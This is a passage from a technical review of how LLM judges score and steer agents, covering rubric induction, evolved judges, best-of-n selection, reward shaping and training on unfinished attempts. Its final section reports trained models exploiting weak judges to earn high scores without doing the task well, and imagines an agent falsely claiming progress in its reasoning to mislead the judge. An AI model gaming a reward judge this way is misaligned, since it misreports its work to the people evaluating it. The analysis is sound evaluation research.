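The formula suggests one way this could happen. If a shopper asks for butter and the agent buys plant-based meat, the product may still match every requested attribute, the pack size and the price limit, so a program that counts matches would give it a high score. But the true reward is zero if the product's title shares no nouns with the title of the product behind the request, and the judge never sees that second title. Teng and colleagues do not report how many of the total failures were of this kind.

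Minimising the average error also does little to prevent such mistakes when they are rare. Only 15 of the 500 attempts in the first set were total failures. The extra credit they received raised the judge's MAE by 0.007, while more accurate scores for the other attempts lowered it by 0.109.

If the errors in each group stayed the same, the fixed-rubric judge would have the lower MAE once total failures reached about a third of attempts (31% using the first set and 34% using the second). The evolved judge is therefore better suited to comparing fairly competent shopping programs than to screening a poor one.

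### Rewriting only the rubric

*RubricForge*, the method in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, changes only the judge's written criteria, not its model or code. It starts with a generic rubric and a set of finished attempts whose outcomes are known. The judge scores four attempts at a time as pass or fail. A model then revises the rubric using the attempts the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. The revised rubric must describe evidence visible in the record, such as a failed tool call. After about 200 judgements for the customer-service tasks and 150 for WebShop, the method keeps the rubric whose verdicts best match the outcomes in a separate validation set.

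For customer service, the resulting rubric has five criteria: the agent authenticated the user, verified the order, fulfilled the request with the user's explicit confirmation, used its tools without errors and communicated clearly. They direct the judge to what happened before the closing message, which addresses the judge's tendency to pass an agent because it sounds successful.

On new customer-service conversations, false passes fell from 9 to 6 out of 52 failures. This is a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. The two judges disagreed only on these three conversations. If both were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same judge one time in four, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

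The new rubric also did not improve verdicts on successful conversations, of which the judge still passed only 2 out of 10. Overall, the judge was right 77% of the time with the new rubric and 73% with the generic one, while a rule that fails every conversation would be right 84% of the time.

Removing one criterion at a time gives some idea of what the rubric contributes. The judge made one more false pass without the criterion about fulfilling the request, and one fewer without the criterion about tool errors. Removing any of the other three changed nothing. The improvement may therefore depend mainly on asking whether the agent did what the user wanted, which a developer could add to a prompt without any optimisation.

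Labelled examples do not always help. When the researchers added four to the generic prompt instead of rewriting the rubric, false passes rose to 17. They believe the examples made the judge more likely to pass fluent attempts.

In WebShop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The new rubric improved the rank correlation with the true reward from 0.37 to 0.41 but increased the MAE from 0.288 to 0.336. The MAE may have risen because the rubric's wording fails a purchase that misses any criterion. That rule suits a strict pass-or-fail measure, but it gives too low a score to a jacket that meets five requirements out of six. It makes the judge more likely to score too harshly, which JET's evolved judge had learned to avoid.

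### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled attempts | Model | Scoring rule | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateFactory | None | A strong reasoning model, with three prompts per step | None, but the goal must describe a final state | Every step |
| Isotonic calibration | 500 | Any judge that gives numerical scores | None | Finished attempts |
| Evolved judge | 800, including 300 for selection | A strong coding model during development | Stable, and predictable from visible text | Finished attempts |
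| Induced rubric | 104 to 111, including 24 to 26 for selection | A 7-billion-parameter judge in the published test | None, but the outcomes must be known | Finished attempts |

The evolved judge does not need to be given the scoring rule, but there must be a rule to discover. Teng and colleagues did not test whether the judge would work under a different formula. If a developer already knows the rule and can read the necessary facts from the log, writing the calculation by hand may be simpler than evolving it.

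For a household agent, StateFactory is the most directly useful of these methods, because it can score an unfinished attempt and needs no labels. It is worth trying when the goal describes a final state and a capable reasoning model is available. The plain judge with reasoning turned on does better on the benchmark when most of the work is preparation, as in BlocksWorld, or when only a model such as Qwen3-14B is available.

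## What the error costs when the scores steer an agent

StateFactory and the evolved judge both reduce the measured error, but a developer steering an agent with the scores cares about how well the agent performs. The judge with the lower average error does not always guide the agent better, because different uses of the scores depend on different information. For example, choosing between two actions only requires the scores to put them in the right order, while training an agent also requires the gaps between scores to be meaningful.

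### Order and magnitude

Suppose a judge scores several attempts at one task. Let $v_i$ be the true value of attempt *i*, and suppose every score is off by the same amount *b*, so that $s_i = v_i + b$. The average score is then off by *b* too, and the offset cancels when each score is compared with the average:

$$s_i - \bar s = (v_i + b) - (\bar v + b) = v_i - \bar v$$

Many training methods reward an attempt for scoring above its group's average. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before the Rollout Ends* that a judge whose scores are all too high or too low by the same amount gives these methods the same signal as a perfect judge. The error can even differ between tasks, as long as it is the same for every attempt at a given task. Mean absolute error would still include it in full.

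Picking the best attempt is less demanding still, since any scores in the right order lead to the same choice. Training needs more than order. Yao and colleagues show this by writing the training update as a sum over pairs of attempts:

$$\text{update} \propto \sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

Here $g_i$ is the change to the agent that would make attempt *i* more likely. If the judge ranks the attempts correctly, every pair has the right sign, but the gap between the two scores determines how much the pair counts. Suppose three attempts have true values of 0, 0.1 and 1, and the judge gives them 0, 0.9 and 1. Training would then put much more weight on the small difference between the first two than on the large difference between the last two. Random distortions of this kind average out over many groups of attempts, but a bias that always favours the same behaviour doesn't.

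The WebShop judges' errors depend on how a purchase turned out, so they don't shift every score by the same amount. An invented example shows how this can mislead, using the average scores from the first set of purchases that Teng and colleagues analysed. Program A always achieves an average partial success, while Program B makes a perfect purchase half the time and fails completely the other half.

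| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean reward | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Fixed-rubric judge | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Evolved judge | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The evolved judge has a much lower average error on that set, but it would choose the worse program because it gives total failures too much credit. The fixed-rubric judge would narrowly choose the better one. Real programs failed totally in only 3% to 4% of purchases, so the evolved judge's weakness could rarely change which program ranked higher.

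### Choosing the next action

Shen and colleagues used StateFactory's scores to help a ReAct agent choose its actions. At each step, a prompted model first shortlists three of the available actions, or five in ScienceWorld. StateFactory then estimates the state that each action would lead to and scores the action by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal:

$$r_t = S(s_{t+1}, g) - S(s_t, g) - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{repetition}]$$

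S is the similarity between a state and the goal, and the last term penalises repeating earlier behaviour. The agent receives the shortlist with these scores and makes the final choice itself.

All the candidates start from the same state, so $S(s_t, g)$ does not affect their order, but it can change the sign of the score, which the agent can also see. In the potato example with invented similarities, StateFactory's score falls from 0.50 to 0.45 when the agent takes the potato, so the agent would see a score of −0.05 for an action it has to take.

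| Environment | ReAct | ReAct with StateFactory | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 34.33% | 55.97% | 21.64 |
| BlocksWorld | 85.00% | 93.00% | 8.00 |
| ScienceWorld | 22.63% | 35.03% | 12.40 |

The ALFWorld percentages match 46 and 75 successes in 134 tasks, which would make the gain more than three standard errors. If the BlocksWorld test had 100 tasks, its gain would be slightly under two standard errors.

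Shen and colleagues did not run the same agent with a plain judge's scores, so the results do not show that StateFactory's lower error caused the gains. Other changes to the agent may have contributed, including the repetition penalty and the extra computation. The shortlist prompt also contains advice that could help without any scores, such as avoiding loops and containers already found empty. In BlocksWorld it recommends freeing blocked blocks first, and in ScienceWorld it warns about the penalty for focusing on the wrong object.

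The BlocksWorld result is a particular reason for doubt, because the agent improved by eight points even though StateFactory has a larger error there than the plain judge. A better test would keep the shortlist and the penalty and replace StateFactory's scores, first with a plain judge's and then with random numbers.

Shen and colleagues also combined StateFactory with a model that predicts the environment's responses, so that an agent could search through possible actions before taking any. They present this as a case study and give no success rates.

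### Choosing among several attempts

An agent can also try a task several times and have a judge pick the best attempt. In Xia and colleagues' early 2025 comparison, a single attempt scored 52.7 on average over all nine tasks. The prompted judge's choice among five attempts scored 52.1, so the four extra attempts did not help. The trained reward model's choice scored 61.5.

They repeated the comparison with a stronger agent, which they had first trained on expert demonstrations.

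| Environment | Single attempt | Judge's choice of five | Trained model's choice of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 61.4 | 60.5 | 71.0 |
| ALFWorld | 71.6 | 64.9 | 94.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 66.6 | 62.3 | 76.1 |

The ALFWorld figures are success rates. If the judge and the trained model chose from the same attempts, the judge picked a failed attempt in at least 30% of the tasks when a successful one was available. A developer would have done better to run the agent once without the judge.

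The trained model also helped choose among unfinished attempts. In a *beam search*, the agent keeps the five most promising partial attempts and tries five next actions for each. When the trained model chose which attempts to keep, the scores rose to 75.3 in WebShop, 96.3 in ALFWorld and 82.6 in ScienceWorld. Xia and colleagues did not test the prompted judge in this search.

They take the judge's poor results to suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model cannot guide an agent effectively without training on rewards. The comparison is nearly two years old and tested only this small judge, so it is weak evidence of what a strong judge of late 2026 could do. Even the small judge scored slightly higher than the trained model on one set of software-tool tasks (83.1 against 82.1).

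More recent results with larger models are better. Yao and colleagues tested a method called Contextual Early Reward on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check whether a solution works. The judge writes scoring criteria for each problem, using lessons from similar past problems, and scores a group of unfinished attempts against them. The agent then continues from the most promising attempts. The scores are meant to predict final success, so they are closer to expected return than to realised progress.

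With Nemotron 3 Ultra as both agent and judge, this method solved 67.6% of the problems. Picking one of eight finished attempts at random solved 58.6%, the best alternative judge solved 63.4%, and a perfect choice among the eight would have solved 76.2%. The method also changes which attempts the agent makes, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the judge's choices.

The study also measured how often coarse scores left a judge unable to choose because two or more attempts tied for first place. An existing method that writes criteria for each problem produced such ties in 57% of the problems with Nemotron and 89% with another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Contextual Early Reward, which responds to ties by writing further criteria for only the tied attempts, had first-place ties in 11% to 13% of cases with Nemotron and 3% to 21% with Qwen, depending on how many steps the agent had taken.

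### Rewriting a shopping program

Teng and colleagues ran five searches for each judge. In each search, GPT-5.5 rewrote a shopping program over 40 rounds, and a new version replaced the old one if the judge gave it a higher mean score on 500 non-clothing tasks. Some searches started from a basic program and others from one already tuned on clothing tasks. The researchers calculated the true rewards afterwards.

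| Starting program | Source of scores | Reward at start | Reward after search | Reward on new tasks | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | GPT-5.5's own ratings | 0.304 | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.012 |
| Basic | Fixed-rubric judge | 0.306 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.008 |
| Basic | Evolved judge | 0.315 | 0.780 | 0.792 | 0 |
| Tuned on clothing | Fixed-rubric judge | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.020 |
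| Tuned on clothing | Evolved judge | 0.626 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0 |

With the basic program as the starting point, the evolved judge leads the fixed-rubric judge by 0.083, or about two and a half standard errors. On new tasks the lead is 0.091, or more than three standard errors. With the tuned program as the starting point, the lead is 0.036, which is only about one standard error and could be due to chance.

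The fixed-rubric judge scores good purchases far too low, but the program it finally selected was almost as good as the best one its searches produced. Selecting the best one would have raised the reward from 0.697 to 0.705 (a selection regret of 0.008) and closed about 10% of the gap to the evolved judge. Most of the gap exists because the evolved judge's searches produced better programs.

A judge has two ways to influence which programs a search produces. First, GPT-5.5 reads the judge's written criticism before it makes the next change. When the fixed-rubric judge criticized the price of the rug, which was within the limit, it gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fix something that already worked. Second, the judge decides which program each round builds on, so a wrong choice in round 10 can affect every later round.

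In the fixed-rubric searches, the judge chose wrongly in 17 of the 40 rounds on average, giving its highest score to a program worse than the best so far. The evolved judge, scoring the same programs, always chose the best one. On programs from its own searches, it chose wrongly in 8 rounds on average, but its largest mistake in a search was to choose a program only about 0.02 below the best. On those programs, the fixed-rubric judge chose wrongly in 18 rounds, and its largest mistake was about 0.25. The 10% figure covers only the final choice, so it understates the possible benefit of choosing better throughout the search.

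A second series of searches shows that a judge's average error can be a poor guide to its usefulness. On new clothing tasks, the starting judge, before any evolution, was slightly more accurate than the fixed-rubric judge. But searches guided by it ended with a mean reward of 0.281, no better than the basic program. Improving only this judge's prompt raised the reward to 0.551. The fully evolved judge raised it to 0.698, or 0.658 if GPT-5.5 saw the scores without the written criticism. The difference between the last two rewards is little more than one standard error, so the value of the criticism is uncertain.

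This second series also casts some doubt on the size of the evolved judge's advantage. The evolved judge's result of 0.698 is nearly the same as the fixed-rubric judge's in the first series. Teng and colleagues did not include the fixed-rubric judge in the second series, so the two judges can't be compared directly under those conditions.

In PushT, the block-pushing simulation, the evolved judge makes no errors, so comparing it with the fixed-rubric judge gives a cleaner estimate of how much errors reduce the final result. Starting from a program that covered none of the target, searches reached a coverage of 0.768 with the evolved judge and 0.620 with the fixed-rubric judge. The fixed-rubric judge's average error on the development tasks was only 0.06 to 0.07, but final coverage was 0.148 lower. Final selection accounted for 0.031 of this difference, again a small part. Even with perfect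 scores, coverage stayed well below 1 because GPT-5.5 did not write a better program.

### Training with shaped rewards

Zhao and colleagues used milestone scores to train agents. Under outcome-only training, the agent receives no reward until the task ends. They add the change in the judge's score to the environment's reward at every step:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

Φ is the milestone score, from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.99. If heating the potato raises the score from 0.33 to 0.67, the agent earns 0.99 × 0.67 − 0.33, or about 0.33. If its next step reaches no new milestone, it loses about 0.007, which mildly discourages wandering.

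This is potential shaping, whose payments cancel over an attempt. If later rewards are discounted by γ as usual, the total from step *t* to the end, H steps later, is

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{\ell}\big(\gamma\Phi(x_{t+\ell+1})-\Phi(x_{t+\ell})\big)=\gamma^{H}\Phi(x_T)-\Phi(x_t)$$

All the scores between the first and the last cancel out. If the final score is fixed at zero, as in the classical form of shaping, only the first score remains, and the agent cannot change it. A judge's mistakes could then slow learning, but they could not make a bad policy earn more reward than a good one.

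Zhao and colleagues deliberately give up this protection. They discount later rewards by a factor of 0.94 instead of 0.99, which leaves some weight on the intermediate scores, and they keep the final score. An agent therefore gets more reward if it makes progress early and preserves it, and it gets some reward for a failed attempt that got far. But the judge's mistakes can now affect what the agent learns to prefer. If the judge wrongly gave credit for standing at the microwave with a cold potato, the agent could get more reward by going there early and staying.

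The comparison method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. The table gives success rates, and those for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

| Agent | Environment | Untrained | Outcome only | With milestone scores | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ALFWorld | 10.9% | 53.9% | 60.5% | 6.6 |
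| Qwen2.5-3B | ScienceWorld | 8.6% | 51.6% | 55.4% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 15.6% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 13.3% | 66.4% | 74.7% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 22.7% | 48.4% | 53.6% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 19.5% | 43.0% | 46.1% | 3.1 |

The milestone scores helped in all six cases, by 5.1 points on average. The judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was much worse at matching situations to the right milestone in ScienceWorld than in ALFWorld, but the average gain was the same in both. Zhao and colleagues did not train agents with a better or worse judge, so the results do not show how much the judge's accuracy matters.

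Some of the gain from the milestone scores may come from two other differences between the methods rather than from the quality of the judge's scores. The new method gives each step its own credit, whereas outcome-only training gives every action in an attempt the same credit. The new method also takes its milestones from a successful expert attempt at each task, which outcome-only training does not use.

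### Training on unfinished attempts

In September 2026, Yao and colleagues trained coding agents without running the tests during training. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen agent worked on each problem for at most 40 turns, and a judge then scored the unfinished attempts. A stronger model had written the scoring criteria by comparing earlier attempts whose test results were known.

Yao and colleagues report that the judge's scores agreed with the test results on roughly 60% to 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. During training, agreement was 60.9% over 21,938 pairs, with ties counted as disagreements. Agents trained on the judge's scores still solved 51.6% of new problems, compared with 49.7% after ordinary training on complete attempts and 44.5% without training. The gap between the two training methods is small, and the published intervals don't include variation between training runs,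 so it is safer to call the methods comparable. Training with the judge used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the preparation of the criteria.

Low agreement is partly unavoidable when attempts are unfinished, because test results are a noisy guide to which unfinished attempt was better. Suppose one attempt has a 60% chance of success and another has a 40% chance. If exactly one succeeds, it will be the first 69% of the time, so even a judge that knew both chances exactly would agree with the tests on only 69% of such pairs.

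The judge's scores also made more of the attempts usable. Ordinary training discarded 34.3% of groups because every attempt in the group had the same test result, which left nothing to learn from comparing them. The judge's scores differed too little in only 9.9% of groups. A noisy signal from many groups can apparently be as useful as a more accurate signal from fewer.

### Agents that exploit the judge

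A fixed benchmark also cannot show how often the judge will err during training, because the agent keeps changing to obtain higher scores and can find and exploit mistakes that were rare in the attempts used to test the judge.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) tested 8-billion-parameter judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning, respectively, and their agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The researchers then trained other models to get high scores from these judges and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

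Models trained against the low-effort judge earned high scores from it sooner than those trained against the medium-effort judge. In gpt-oss-120b's evaluation, however, they exploited their judge more severely and produced worse answers. Training against the high-effort judge led to the best scores on average. Effort may therefore matter more in training than gpt-oss-20b's benchmark errors suggest, since those were nearly identical at low and medium effort.

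A judge's agreement on a fixed test poorly predicted how well it resisted exploitation by models trained against it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason had an agreement of 87.8, compared with 85.9 for a 4-billion-parameter judge that did. Yet models trained against the larger judge exploited it severely and received low scores from gpt-oss-120b, while models trained against the smaller judge received high scores. But high reasoning effort did not prevent exploitation, since some of these models learned to earn high scores, even from gpt-oss-120b, without answering the request well.

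These experiments used general requests to a chatbot, where a model can write whatever it likes. An agent in ALFWorld has less freedom because the environment reports whether the potato is hot. The agent might still mislead a judge that reads its reasoning, for instance by writing that it has already heated the potato. Zhao and colleagues include the agent's reasoning in their definition of what the judge evaluates, so their method could be open to this. But they measured success by the final state of the environment, and success rose in every case, so any such exploitation did not outweigh the benefit of the scores.
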